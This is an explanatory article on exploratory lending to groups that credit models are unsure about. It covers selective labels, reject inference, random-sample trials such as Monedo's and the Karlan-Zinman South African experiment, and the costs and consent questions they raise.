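# Exploratory lending to groups a credit model is unsure about: its costs, its limits and the question of consent

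## Why a lender learns only about the people it lends to

Credit scoring means predicting from an applicant's records how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender fits a statistical model to the histories of its past borrowers, uses the model to score each new applicant, and approves those who score at or above an approval threshold. In exploratory lending, the lender also approves some applicants who score below the threshold, at least partly to find out whether they repay.

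A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so it has no repayment history for anyone it refused and very little for groups it has mostly refused. Exploratory loans would supply the missing data, but they would also leave some borrowers in default, with a damaged credit record and a debt they cannot pay. Those borrowers may not know that their loan was partly an experiment.

Researchers call this gap in the data selective labels. A label is the outcome a model should predict, and here labels exist only for people who received a favourable decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats lending as one of several cases. Another is bail, where a judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out what that defendant would have done if released. D'Amour (2025) makes the general point in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when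 humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new decision system come from the old system it would replace.

A lender can lack repayment records for most of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 files of LendingClub, an American online lender. They contain 53,367 loans with a known outcome, including 8,644 defaults, and 337,277 rejected applications, so repayment outcomes are known for about one application in seven. A German bank whose data appear in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The bank's records are compatible with any default rate among all applicants from 1.7%, if everyone it refused would have repaid, to 61%, if none of them would have.

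### How a wrong refusal survives

Take a lender that earns 100 on each loan repaid and loses 600 on each default. It breaks even on a group when gains match losses:

100 × (1 − p) = 600 × p

where p is the share of the group's loans that default. This gives p = 1/7, or 14.3%. Suppose the lender once made 50 loans to recent immigrants and 10 of them defaulted. That is 20%, well over break-even, so the lender stopped lending to newcomers.

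Suppose the true default rate among newcomers is 12%. The lender is then turning away loans that would earn it 16 each on average, and people who would have repaid are going without credit. Moderate bad luck is enough to cause this. With a true rate of 12%, a group of 50 loans will have ten or more defaults about 7% of the time. It will have eight or more, enough to push the observed rate past break-even, about a quarter of the time.

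The mistake persists because the lender makes no loans to newcomers and so never sees whether they would repay. Next year, its records will still show 10 defaults in 50. The opposite mistake would not last nearly as long. If the lender had seen five defaults in 50 from a group whose true rate was 25%, it would have kept lending and discovered the error from its losses once the loans came due.

Checking the model against past data does not help, because the past data have the same hole. In the notation of *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the lender can compute

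E[(Y − μ(X))² | Z = 1]

which is the average squared gap between what borrowers did (Y) and what the model predicted from their records (μ(X)), among people it approved (Z = 1). What it wants is the same average over everyone who applied. The two can differ a great deal, and nothing in the first reveals by how much.

If a credit model is built only on applicants the lender approved, its scores for rejected applicants are not independent evidence that the lender chose well. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, used such a model to score 264 rejected applicants. The model put 256 in the high-risk class, eight in the medium class and none in the low one. The paper concludes that the rejections rested on genuine signs of risk. That may be true, but nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid.

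*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes reject inference, the statistical repair most popular with lenders, which fills in the missing outcomes by estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers dispute how far such repairs can go. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail here, even when the decision-maker used no information hidden from the analyst. One reason is that these corrections typically give extra weight to approved people who resemble the refused, which is impossible if the lender refused everyone of a certain kind.

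### Chance, and ignorance that more data would cure

The lender's 20% estimate is imprecise. With 10 defaults in 50 loans, the usual 95% interval is 0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 50), or roughly 9% to 31%. Newcomers might be good credit risks or very bad ones. They are an uncertain group, meaning applicants for whom the model's estimates are imprecise because there are few or poor records on them.

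More loans would narrow the interval, but they would not show which newcomers will default. Even if the lender knew that the rate was exactly 12%, it could not predict which twelve in every hundred borrowers would lose a job, fall ill or stop paying for some other reason. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), use the standard terms "epistemic" for uncertainty that comes from ignorance, which more information could in principle reduce, and "aleatoric" for uncertainty due to chance. They add that the boundary between the two can shift. If the lender starts collecting bank statements, some defaults that looked like chance may turn out to be predictable from spending patterns, though the lender would then need more borrowers to learn those patterns from.

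Because of selective labels, more data does not always reduce a lender's uncertainty. Our lender could make another 100,000 loans to its usual customers and know no more about the newcomers' default rate. For this reason, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proposes splitting epistemic uncertainty into a part that shrinks with more data of the same kind and a part that shrinks only with data from a different source. A lender's uncertainty about the people it refuses is of the second kind, and exploratory loans are a way to get data from a different source.

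A lender can shut out a group that is as safe as the rest simply because it has less data on that group. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, simulated a population of 500 in which everybody had a 95% chance of repaying, whatever their race. Their cautious lender approved an applicant only if the lower end of the 95% interval around the predicted chance of repayment was above 90%. White applicants always got loans, but non-white applicants got none whenever they made up less than 30% of the population, because the smaller sample left a wider interval. Goodman and Flaxman point out that the gap then compounds, because each round of lending adds records on the group the lender already knows best.

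### Noisier scores for some Americans

*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) provides the largest body of evidence that real lenders face this kind of imbalance. Blattner and Nelson linked 50 million American consumers' credit reports, from the credit bureau TransUnion, to data on address, income, race and mortgages. They then examined how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants.

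Blattner and Nelson also faced the problem of selective labels, since a rejected applicant has no mortgage to default on. They used applicants' other debts instead. More than 90% of applicants had another loan or card on file, and the study counted someone as defaulting if they fell 90 days or more behind on one of these within two years. It measured accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for the rest, or 7% lower for minority applicants. For the poorest quarter of applicants it was 0.787, against 0.868, or 9% lower. The gaps tended to be smaller among approved applicants, so a lender that tested its score only on its own customers would underestimate them.

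Blattner and Nelson trained their own models, fitted separate ones for each group, and reweighted the data so that each group counted equally, but the gap in accuracy between groups barely changed. Accuracy was lower for people with less in their credit reports, with an AUC of 0.72 among those with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 among those with ten to fourteen. Differences in what the files contained accounted for 46% to 53% of the gap between groups. That figure covers thin files, files with a past default and files showing only one type of loan. Most of the remaining gap appeared among people with clean records. Adding data on payday loans did not shrink it, and Blattner and Nelson suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict. If they are right, that part of the gap is due more to chance than to missing information, and no amount of exploratory lending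 would remove it.

Few people in the groups a credit model is unsure about are missing from the credit system altogether. In the United States, the typical member of such a group has a score, but a less informative one. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) puts the share of American adults with no credit record at 2.7% in 2020, with another 9.8% whose record was too sparse or too old to score. It also cuts the US consumer bureau's much-quoted estimate of the share with no record in 2010 from 11% to 5.8%.

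To see how noise becomes refusals, consider a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model of a mortgage lender. The lender's best estimate x of an applicant's creditworthiness is a weighted average of the applicant's score s and the average μ for the applicant's group:

x = (h × s + h₀ × μ) / (h + h₀)

Here h is the precision of the score (one divided by the variance of its noise), and h₀ is higher when the members of the group are more alike. When the score is noisy, h is small and x stays close to μ, however good the applicant's own record is. If μ is below the approval threshold, the lender refuses nearly the whole group, including members it would want as customers.

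To quantify this, the paper uses a natural experiment that shows how applicants near the approval threshold repay. American banks lend more freely in some areas just before regulators examine their record of serving local communities, and the extra loans go to such applicants. The paper's estimates imply that the standard deviation of score noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Giving minority applicants scores as precise as everyone else's would raise their approval rate by 8 percentage points, about half of the difference between the groups. Nearly half of that gain would come from approving good risks whom lenders now refuse. For low-income applicants the same change would add only 0.8 points, partly because lenders would also refuse some borrowers they now approve by mistake. The paper's headline claim that equal precision would halve the disparity in approvals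 therefore holds only for minority applicants.

These results support exploratory lending less directly than they might seem to, because Blattner and Nelson found mostly a shortage of information about each person, while a lender with 50 old loans to newcomers is short of information about the group. Exploratory loans to newcomers would let the lender estimate the group's default rate fairly quickly, but would help it tell one newcomer from another only if something in their files distinguishes them. A slower benefit is that a borrower who repays a loan that the lender reports to a credit bureau has more credit history the next time they apply. Blattner and Nelson borrow the term hysteresis for the reverse process, in which people without credit build up poor records that keep them from getting it.

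### An uncertain group may be riskier than its score

The evidence does not show that groups with noisy scores are generally better risks than lenders think, and some of it suggests they are worse.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019 by a large American online platform. Software decided every approval and price. If a lender judges risk correctly and prices accordingly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. So Black borrowers and men paid less for credit than their repayment justified, and women paid more.

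Coots and colleagues trace this at least in part to the risk model. The platform would not share its own risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same variables, leaving out race and gender as the law requires. The substitute underestimated default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women. These errors are the substitute's, but the platform's actual prices fit the same pattern: at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. The researchers inferred race and gender, mainly from names. The repayment data cover only loans the platform made, so they cannot show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

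The raw default rates in the audit were 13.4% for Black borrowers, 10.7% for White borrowers and 11.3% overall. Coots and colleagues warn against reading much into such figures. A lender that predicted risk perfectly and applied one threshold to everybody would still see different default rates if one group had more members just inside the threshold.

A much larger data set shows the same pattern for race. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black individuals fell at least 90 days behind on some debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of White and 39% of Asian individuals. Noise by itself can produce differences like these. A good score from a noisy process is partly luck, so the person's risk is probably closer to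 their group's average than the score suggests. If that average is worse, the score understates their risk. Blattner and Nelson demonstrated this effect in simulations. Whatever the cause, a lender that approved more Black applicants at 650 because it thought their scores were too low would, on these figures, be wrong on average.

Better information can therefore raise or lower approvals, depending on what the information is. Blattner and Nelson's more precise scores separate good risks from bad ones within a group, and minority approvals rise. When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their substitute model, predicted approvals for Black applicants fell by about 3 points. The addition did almost nothing to help the model distinguish between individuals (the AUC went from 0.665 to 0.667), and mostly shifted each group's predictions towards that group's average.

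### The price of finding out

Back to the lender and its 50 old loans. It could settle the matter by approving newcomers at random and waiting. To estimate a true default rate of 12% to within 3 points either way, with 95% confidence, it needs

n = 1.96² × 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.03²

which comes to about 451 loans. What they cost depends on the answer. If the true rate is 12%, about 54 of the borrowers default and the lender makes some 7,200, so the experiment pays for itself. If the true rate is 25%, about 113 default and it loses around 33,800. Going by its current estimate of 20%, it would budget for 90 defaults and a loss of about 18,000.

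It is difficult to approve such a trial on the basis of its expected cost, because the cost depends on the default rate the lender is trying to learn. The earlier interval for that rate, 9% to 31%, includes values at which the trial would be profitable and values at which its losses would be disastrous.

Even 451 loans would not quite settle whether the default rate is below break-even, because an interval from 9% to 15% still includes the break-even rate of 14.3%. If the observed rate stayed at 12%, the lender would need about 777 loans before the whole interval fell below break-even. If the observed rate were 25%, only about 63 loans would be enough to put the interval above break-even, and a lender that could stop there would lose under 5,000. In practice it may not be able to stop there, because defaults take months or years to appear and it may already have made most of the loans.

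Statisticians call this a choice between exploration (acting to gain information) and exploitation (acting on the best current estimate). Bandit algorithms are methods for balancing the two over repeated decisions. For this lender, the right balance depends on how many newcomers will apply later. If the true default rate is 12%, the lender gains 16 from each future loan, and a few hundred applicants a year would soon justify the risk. These figures leave out the harm to the 54 or 113 borrowers who would default.

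### What "raising default rates" can mean

People who disagree about whether exploratory lending raises default rates may be talking about different quantities: the default rate on all the lender's approved loans, the rate on approved loans within the group the model is unsure about, or sometimes the number of borrowers who default.

Suppose the lender has made 10,000 loans, including the 50 to newcomers, and 800 have defaulted. Adding the 451 exploratory loans changes the three quantities as follows.

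| | Before | After, if the true rate is 12% | After, if the true rate is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate, all approved loans | 8.0% | 8.2% | 8.7% |
| Default rate, loans to newcomers | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Number of people who default | 800 | 854 | 913 |

In the middle column, the newcomers' default rate drops by a third while 54 more of them default. A lender could publish the first fact without mentioning the second. The group's rate could also have risen if the lender had previously approved only a few newcomers with outstanding records and then started lending at random. The rate on all approved loans hardly changes in any of these cases, since 451 loans are a small share of a book of 10,000. That overall rate can reasonably reassure a bank supervisor worried about the lender's solvency, but it is almost useless for judging what happened to the newcomers.

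## What a random sample of loans is worth, and what can replace it

Monedo, an online lender founded in Germany in 2012 as Kreditech, once ran a trial of this kind on its applicants in general. It made small consumer loans in Spain and normally used a scorecard, or credit model, to decide applications. In the trial, it granted 1,967 loans without using the scorecard. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compares these loans with 39,579 that Monedo approved in the usual way and 18,047 applications that it refused. Three of the paper's five authors worked for Monedo at the time.

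Of the loans Monedo approved in the usual way, 39% went bad, meaning the borrower fell at least three months behind. The share was 66% for the unscored loans, on which about 1,300 people fell that far behind.

The 66% default rate covers both applicants the scorecard would have approved and applicants it would have refused. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20% to 40%. If the would-be approvals defaulted at the usual 39%, the would-be refusals defaulted at a rate between 73% and 84%. That would mean roughly 1,000 to 1,150 people defaulted on a loan the scorecard would have denied them, and between 190 and 430 repaid one. The counts in the data set suggest an acceptance rate of 69%, but that cannot be right for the random sample, because its default rate would then have reached only 58% even if every would-be refusal had defaulted.

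So the scorecard was mostly right about the people it rejected. Monedo lost money on the random loans, but they were better data for building a model. Kozodoi and colleagues fitted one simple model to the random loans and another to the usual loans. The model built on random loans predicted better on all four of their accuracy measures, although the other had twenty times as many loans to learn from. For their main experiments, they set the random loans aside as a test and used them to find out how well a lender can do without random lending.

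### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

In the crudest form of reject inference, the lender counts every refused applicant as a defaulter. On Monedo's data, a model built this way had an AUC of 0.668 on the random sample, compared with 0.798 for a model that ignored the refusals.

Self-learning is less crude. The lender trains a model on approved loans, uses it to score the refused applicants, and picks out those whose predicted outcomes are most certain. It adds them to the training data as though they had repaid or defaulted as predicted, then retrains the model and repeats. The danger is that a mistake in one round becomes training data for the next.

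Kozodoi and colleagues propose a more cautious version called bias-aware self-learning, which builds on a method some of them had published in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). An algorithm trained on the approved applicants first measures how closely each refused applicant resembles them. The method then drops the least similar applicants, because guesses about them would be unreliable, and the most similar, because they would add little new information.

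The method draws a random batch from the people who remain and scores it with logistic regression, a simple model that rarely makes extreme predictions. It labels only the applicants at the two ends of the ranking, adding those with the lowest risk scores to the data as repayers and those with the highest as defaulters. It adds more defaulters than repayers because refused applicants are presumably riskier on the whole. A more powerful model, built from many small decision trees, then trains on the real and guessed outcomes together. The cycle repeats until that model stops improving.

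The AUC on the random sample rose from 0.798 to 0.817. If Monedo had approved the 20% to 40% of applicants that each model rated safest, 22.1% of them would have defaulted with the new method and 23.9% without it. Kozodoi and colleagues value the improvement at $2.97 per loan. They assume that the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes and that loans are for $375 at 17.33% interest, figures that come from American payday lending rather than Monedo's contracts.

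Most of the gain came from being selective about which refused applicants to label. Ordinary self-learning left the default rate at 23.9%, no better than ignoring the refusals. Adding the initial filter lowered it to 23.1%, a bigger improvement than from any other single step. In simulations, where every refused applicant's repayment outcome was known, the best versions of the method labelled only 3% to 9% of them. The method recovered about a quarter of the performance lost by training the model without refused applicants' outcomes. Real outcomes could have added at most the remaining three quarters, which in that simulated market was about 4.5 percentage points on the default rate among approved applicants.

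This restraint makes the method a poor tool for a group the model is unsure about. Recent immigrants with foreign work histories and no local credit record may be the applicants who look least like past borrowers, and the filter would discard them. Any who pass the filter may be labelled as guessed defaults because the old model rated them as poor risks. *Reject Inference Amplifying Bias or Achieving Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2025) raises the possibility that, for any protected group refused disproportionately often, such guesses amplify whatever unfairness produced the refusals.

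Reject inference has a different problem when the lender refused people for reasons missing from its data. For example, a loan officer might refuse an applicant with a good score because of a court judgment that the model does not use. Banasik and Crook (2005), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, describe this as a missing variable that links approval to repayment. An older technique, the Heckman model, is meant to correct for it by estimating approval and repayment jointly. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, the Heckman model beat their own method once staff overruled the scorecard on more than about a fifth of applications, but it did very badly when staff rarely did so. A lender usually cannot tell from its own records how much the missing reasons matter.

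### Testing a model on people who never borrowed

Better testing was worth much more than better training. In the simulations, a test on past customers alone predicted a 1.4% default rate among the safest applicants, but the real rate was 21%.

Kozodoi and colleagues instead test a model on approved and refused applicants together, using a procedure they call Bayesian evaluation. For approved applicants they use the real outcomes. For each refused applicant they take a probability of default from an old score and draw an outcome at random, so somebody with a 70% chance of default is counted as a defaulter in about seven draws out of ten. They then calculate the model's accuracy as if all the outcomes were real, and repeat both steps until the average accuracy settles.

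On Monedo's data, testing only on approved applicants gave a typical error of 0.123 in the predicted AUC, and Bayesian evaluation reduced it to 0.011. For the default rate among the safest 20% to 40% of applicants, the typical error fell from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. In the simulations, Bayesian evaluation removed only about half of the error.

To estimate this in money, Kozodoi and colleagues imagined a lender that uses its forecasts to choose what share of applicants to approve, from 10% to 50%. They report that Bayesian evaluation would earn it an extra $29.27 on an average loan of $375. That is nearly 8 cents per dollar lent, which conflicts with the 5.67 cents they give as the largest gain in any of their scenarios. The "eight percent" increase in profit they advertise appears to be the $29.27 divided by the size of the loan, which would make it a share of the amount lent, not of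 profit. Even 5.67 cents, or about $21 a loan, would be seven times the gain from bias-aware self-learning.

### Why the guesses need a random sample

Kozodoi and colleagues could measure these gains only because Monedo had made 1,967 loans at random. They tried nine ways of correcting the training data, and five ranked below ignoring the refusals. A lender without a random sample would have had trouble identifying those five. Most research on reject inference has also lacked such a sample. Of the 28 earlier studies that the paper lists, only seven had a test sample representative of all applicants.

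Bayesian evaluation cannot stand in for the random sample here, because it takes the refused applicants' outcomes from an old score. Return to the lender that believes 20% of newcomers default when the true figure is 12%. For a group whose members default with probability p, a model that predicts q for everyone has an expected squared error of

p × (1 − p) + (p − q)²

Under Bayesian evaluation, the lender draws outcomes with p = 0.20. The old model, which predicts 20%, gets an error of 0.1600, while a new model that correctly predicts 12% gets 0.1664, so the lender keeps the wrong model. With real outcomes, p would be 0.12, and the new model would have the lower error, 0.1056 compared with 0.1120.

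Monedo's old scores were good enough on average for the method to work well, and in the simulations even badly corrupted scores gave better forecasts than leaving the refusals out. But an average over all applicants can hide a large error about a small group, and so can a random sample that is too small. With 1,967 loans, the estimated default rate for all applicants is accurate to within about 2 points. A group that makes up 5% of applicants would contribute about 98 of those loans, and its estimated rate would be accurate only to within about 9 points. To learn about a small group such as newcomers, a lender would have to approve more of them than a random sample would include.

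A rough calculation suggests that a sample like Monedo's could still pay for itself. On the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assume, a loan with a 66% chance of default loses about $80 on average, so the whole sample would lose around $158,000. If the sample helped the lender choose how many applicants to approve, and this brought in $21 a loan, the lender would recover the money after about 7,400 loans, less than a fifth of the number it approved in the usual way. The assumptions are shaky, because on the same terms Monedo's usual loans would lose money too, and the calculation leaves out the effect of default on the thousand or more people who defaulted. The lender could also have had much of that $21 from Bayesian evaluation, without lending to anyone new, if it knew that the method worked on its own applicants.

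### Making the sample smaller or cheaper

A lender can try to reduce the number of exploratory loans it needs by using active learning, a class of methods in which an algorithm picks the cases whose outcomes would improve a model most. *Active Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2021), a paper for the University of Edinburgh's credit scoring conference, applies the idea to refused applicants. It compares three selection rules with random approval and with ordinary reject inference, on simulated and real data.

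Uncertainty sampling, the simplest of the three, approves refused applicants whose predicted chance of default is closest to 50%. Query by committee trains several models and approves the applicants for whom their predictions differ most. Suppose five models put Ana's chance of default at 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52%, and Ben's at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Uncertainty sampling treats the two alike because both average 50%, but query by committee would pick Ben. His outcome would be evidence against some of the models, whereas Ana's would change little because all five predictions for her are close to 50%. The third rule, optimised probabilistic active learning, also takes into account how many similar applicants a new outcome would help to classify.

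In the preliminary results, query by committee did best on both accuracy and profit. This is the strongest argument for choosing exploratory borrowers deliberately, since the lender learns more from each default. *On Optimising Sample Selection in Credit Scoring with Active Learning* (2020) also tests active selection against random choice.

The drawback is that the borrowers no longer represent the applicants. Their outcomes may be excellent for training a model but misleading for testing one, because the algorithm selected unusual people. Models trained on the same approved loans may also all make the same wrong prediction about somebody unlike any past borrower, and a committee of those models would then provide no reason to approve that person.

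Ditrich (2015), in *Selection Bias Reduction in Credit Scoring Models*, keeps the random choice but weights it towards borrowers who would cost less. The data come from a large Czech bank that offered a credit card to randomly chosen clients in 2012, leaving out only the riskiest 5% or so. Of the 3,858 clients in the data, 316 fell at least 90 days behind within a year. Because the bank had turned away so few people, Ditrich could treat the half with the worse scores as refused, then add some of them back and measure how much a model improved.

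Ditrich compared a plain random draw from this half with two weighted draws. In one, a client's chance of selection fell as their probability of default rose. In the other, it fell as their expected loss rose. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the amount owed and by the share the bank would not recover. Both weighted draws took nobody from the worst group. The table gives the results, averaged over 100 repetitions, when each draw added back 20% of the refused half. Losses and profits are for the added clients, scaled so that the plain random draw equals 100.

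| Data used to train the model | AUC | Expected loss | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved half only | 0.695 | – | – |
| Plus a plain random draw | 0.753 | 100 | 100 |
| Plus a draw tilted towards low default risk | 0.739 | 77 | 108 |
| Plus a draw tilted towards low expected loss | 0.747 | 56 | 77 |
| All clients | 0.761 | – | – |

A plain random draw of about 260 people recovered nearly nine tenths of the lost accuracy, and doubling the draw added very little. The small data set may explain part of this gain. Going by Ditrich's default rates, the approved half contained only about 50 defaults for the model to learn from, and the draw added another 30 or so. A bank with thousands of defaults on file should expect a smaller gain.

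The tilted draws also look less attractive once revenue is included. Choosing clients with a low expected loss cut losses by 44%, but it also cut profit, because people who borrow little pay little interest. Under Ditrich's assumption that half of the clients pay interest, all three draws made money because the "refused" half was not very risky, with about 12% defaulting. Monedo had very different results with the applicants it would normally have refused, so the cost of a random sample depends heavily on whom the lender has been refusing.

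A lender would also struggle to copy the draw with the lowest losses because, as Ditrich concedes, the amount owed at default and the share lost are often known only for existing customers. That draw also distorted the data. In four of the five groups of refused clients, the true default rate was between 9% and 12%, but among the people selected it was between 6% and 8%. The draw based on default risk got these four groups about right. It extended the lender's data further down the ranking, but collected nothing on the riskiest group, where a fifth of clients defaulted. Giving every applicant a small chance of approval would avoid this. If the lender approves one in twenty of the riskiest applicants, it can count each of them as twenty when it estimates default rates.

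Lenders can also cut costs by making the loans smaller. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study*, a summary of research by the American bank regulator, describes high-volume lenders that briefly approve every applicant and give low credit limits to those they would normally refuse. This caps the loss on each person, but the lender still doesn't know whether someone who managed a $300 limit would manage a $3,000 one.

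### Buying more information before deciding

A lender may be able to find the applicants likely to repay in a group its model is unsure about by asking each applicant for more information, such as records of rent, electricity or phone bills. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2020) works out which applicants a lender should investigate when investigating uses money it could otherwise lend.

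Their smallest example has 13 applicants and a budget of $2,000. A loan costs $400 and an investigation costs $50. Five applicants have full credit histories, and a loan to any of them is worth $750 to society. The other eight have no credit history. Loans to half of them would be worth $1,000 each and loans to the other half nothing, for an average of $500. A lender that investigates nobody makes five loans to the people with histories, worth $3,750 in total. If it spends $400 investigating the other eight, it can expect to find four good risks, and lending to them is worth $4,000 but leaves no money for the five applicants with full histories.

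The general method relies on the fact that more information is useful only if it might change the decision. Cai and colleagues fix a threshold for approval, calculate how likely each applicant is to end up above it after an investigation, and find the set of investigations within the budget that does the most good. They repeat this for many thresholds and keep the best result. An applicant just below the threshold is worth investigating because their bills could easily change the decision, while somebody far above or below it usually is not.

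They tested the method on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, focusing on the 28% of people who did not own their home. Of these, 60% were creditworthy, compared with 74% of homeowners. The lender had $150,000 to spend and had to deliver at least $50,000 of benefit to the non-owners. It could achieve a total benefit of $102,000 without investigations and $119,000 with them, an increase of 17%.

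Gathering more information about each applicant is a more direct remedy than exploratory loans for the problem that Blattner and Nelson found in American mortgage lending, where lenders had too little information about each person. A lender can check a phone bill without anyone having to default. But the method assumes that the lender already knows what the bill indicates about repayment. Cai and colleagues suggest that a lender could investigate a small random sample of applicants to learn what investigations tend to reveal. That would show how many newcomers pay their phone bills on time, but the lender can learn how well those bills predict loan repayment among newcomers only if somebody has already lent to them. In the German test, the researchers avoided this problem by fitting their model to all 1,000 people in a data set that already recorded their creditworthiness.

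The size of the benefit also depends on how bad a default is. In the German test, a repaid loan counts as a $1,000 gain and a default as a $200 loss, so a loan does good on average even if the borrower has an 80% chance of defaulting. If defaults were counted as more harmful, a lender would make fewer loans to people it had not investigated, and the result of the comparison would change.

### Using records of loans made elsewhere

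Many people whom one lender refuses borrow from another, and a credit bureau often has a record of whether they repaid. The first lender can use that loan as a stand-in for the one it did not make. This is quick and cheap, can cover a very large number of people, and puts nobody into debt who would not have borrowed anyway. It is also much closer to evidence than reject inference, because it uses actual repayments and defaults.

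In *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, Barakova, Glennon and Palvia (2013) used a nationally representative sample of American credit bureau records and found that leaving out refused applicants made a model's predicted default rates significantly less accurate but hardly affected its ability to rank people by risk. If a lender breaks even at a default rate of 14.3%, and the model predicts 10% for a group whose true rate is 20%, the lender will lend to the group and lose money, even if the model ranks the people within it perfectly. The effect on ranking was large in Ditrich's experiment, where the model had far fewer defaults to learn from. Barakova and colleagues agree with Kozodoi's group that testing a score only on approved applicants can mislead.

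Upstart, an American company that uses AI to assess borrowers, now does this on a large scale. According to the shareholder letter in its *2025 Annual Report*, a model released at the end of 2025 combines data on past applicants with similar loans they took out elsewhere. The company says this helps it understand people whom it "historically did not approve or win", and that the gain in accuracy was more than 100 times as large on loans it had not previously won as on its own. The letter doesn't give the size of either gain, so the larger one could still be modest if accuracy on Upstart's own loans hardly improved. The loans Upstart did not win may also include many to people it approved who found a better offer, and their repayment reveals little about the applicants it refused.

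Loans from other lenders have different terms, and terms affect repayment. An applicant whom a bank refused a $10,000 loan at 12% might default on a payday loan because of its fees, and the bank would wrongly conclude that it was right to refuse them. Or they might easily repay $300 on a store card but struggle to repay $10,000. Even if the other loan was identical, the applicant had only that one to repay, and they might have defaulted on both if the bank had also lent to them.

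Refused applicants who got loans elsewhere are not typical of everyone refused, either. Another lender chose them, perhaps because it had seen a payslip or knew the family. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 newcomers and a credit bureau later finds loans for 400 of them, of which 60, or 15%, ended in default. Nobody lent to the other 600, so the default rate for the whole thousand could be anywhere from 6%, if all 600 would have repaid, to 66%, if none would have. Buying records from more bureaus helps only if they include loans that the first one missed. There may be no such loans, because lenders that rely on similar scores tend to refuse the same people.

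## South Africa: a lender approves refused applicants at random

Monedo's data show how many people defaulted on its random loans, but not whether the loans left borrowers better or worse off. Finding that out requires following the borrowers and comparing them with similar people who got no loan. The economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman arranged such a comparison in 2004 with one of South Africa's largest lenders to the working poor. Their paper *Expanding Credit Access* (2008) describes the design and results in detail. Its main conclusions, which the 2010 journal version keeps, are that the loans brought borrowers significant net benefits and that there is some evidence they made money for the lender.

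The lender turned down half of its new applicants, and about 20% of the new borrowers it accepted defaulted. Its senior managers agreed to the experiment because they suspected that branch staff were too strict.

Between September and November 2004, staff at eight branches decided about 2,900 applications from new customers and approved 1,405 of them in the usual way. They then had to sort the other 1,492 into two groups. They labelled 705 "egregiously" uncreditworthy because of a very bad credit history, too much debt, suspected fraud or legal trouble. These applicants had no chance of a loan, while the remaining 787, labelled "marginally" uncreditworthy, entered the experiment.

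For each of the 787 applicants, a loan officer typed some details into a computer program, which displayed "approve" or "reject" at random. Applicants with better credit scores had a 50% chance of approval and those with worse scores had a 25% chance. The program approved 325 people. Managers had told staff to follow the program's decisions, but staff had a financial interest in avoiding bad loans, and they lent to only 172 of the 325, or 53%. They also lent to seven of the 462 people the program had rejected.

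Nearly all borrowers got the lender's standard first loan, which ran for four months at 11.75% a month on the original sum, or about 200% a year. Someone who borrowed 1,000 rand (then about $158) owed four instalments of 367.50 rand, or 1,470 rand in all. The median loan was $127, about 40% of the median borrower's gross monthly income.

The lender told applicants only its final decision, not that the program existed or that chance had played any part. The people who later interviewed them did not know either, because the researchers told the survey firm that the names came from a consumer database. *Small individual loans and mental health* (Fernald, Hamad and colleagues, 2008), a companion study, reports that an ethics panel at Princeton University approved the research, including the lack of full disclosure.

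### Estimating the effect of a loan

Karlan and Zinman used an intention-to-treat comparison: they compared everyone the program had approved with everyone it had rejected, whether or not they got a loan, and adjusted for the two different chances of approval. Comparing the 172 borrowers with everyone else would be misleading, because staff had chosen them from the 325. In the part of the sample that Fernald and colleagues examined, the chosen borrowers had higher incomes and more education than the applicants staff still refused.

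It understates what a loan does, since nearly half of the people approved by the program never got one. The usual correction is

effect of a loan = (average among the approved − average among the rejected) / (0.53 − 0.02)

so the effect on actual borrowers is about twice the raw difference. (Karlan and Zinman's text puts the divisor at 0.45, but their counts give 0.51.) The correction assumes that the program's answer affected people only through the loan. That is plausible here, because they never knew the program existed.

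An independent firm interviewed 626 of the 787 households six to twelve months after they applied, by which time the loans had fallen due. The researchers also obtained credit bureau scores for the whole group at the end of 2005 and the end of 2006.

### Jobs, hunger and stress

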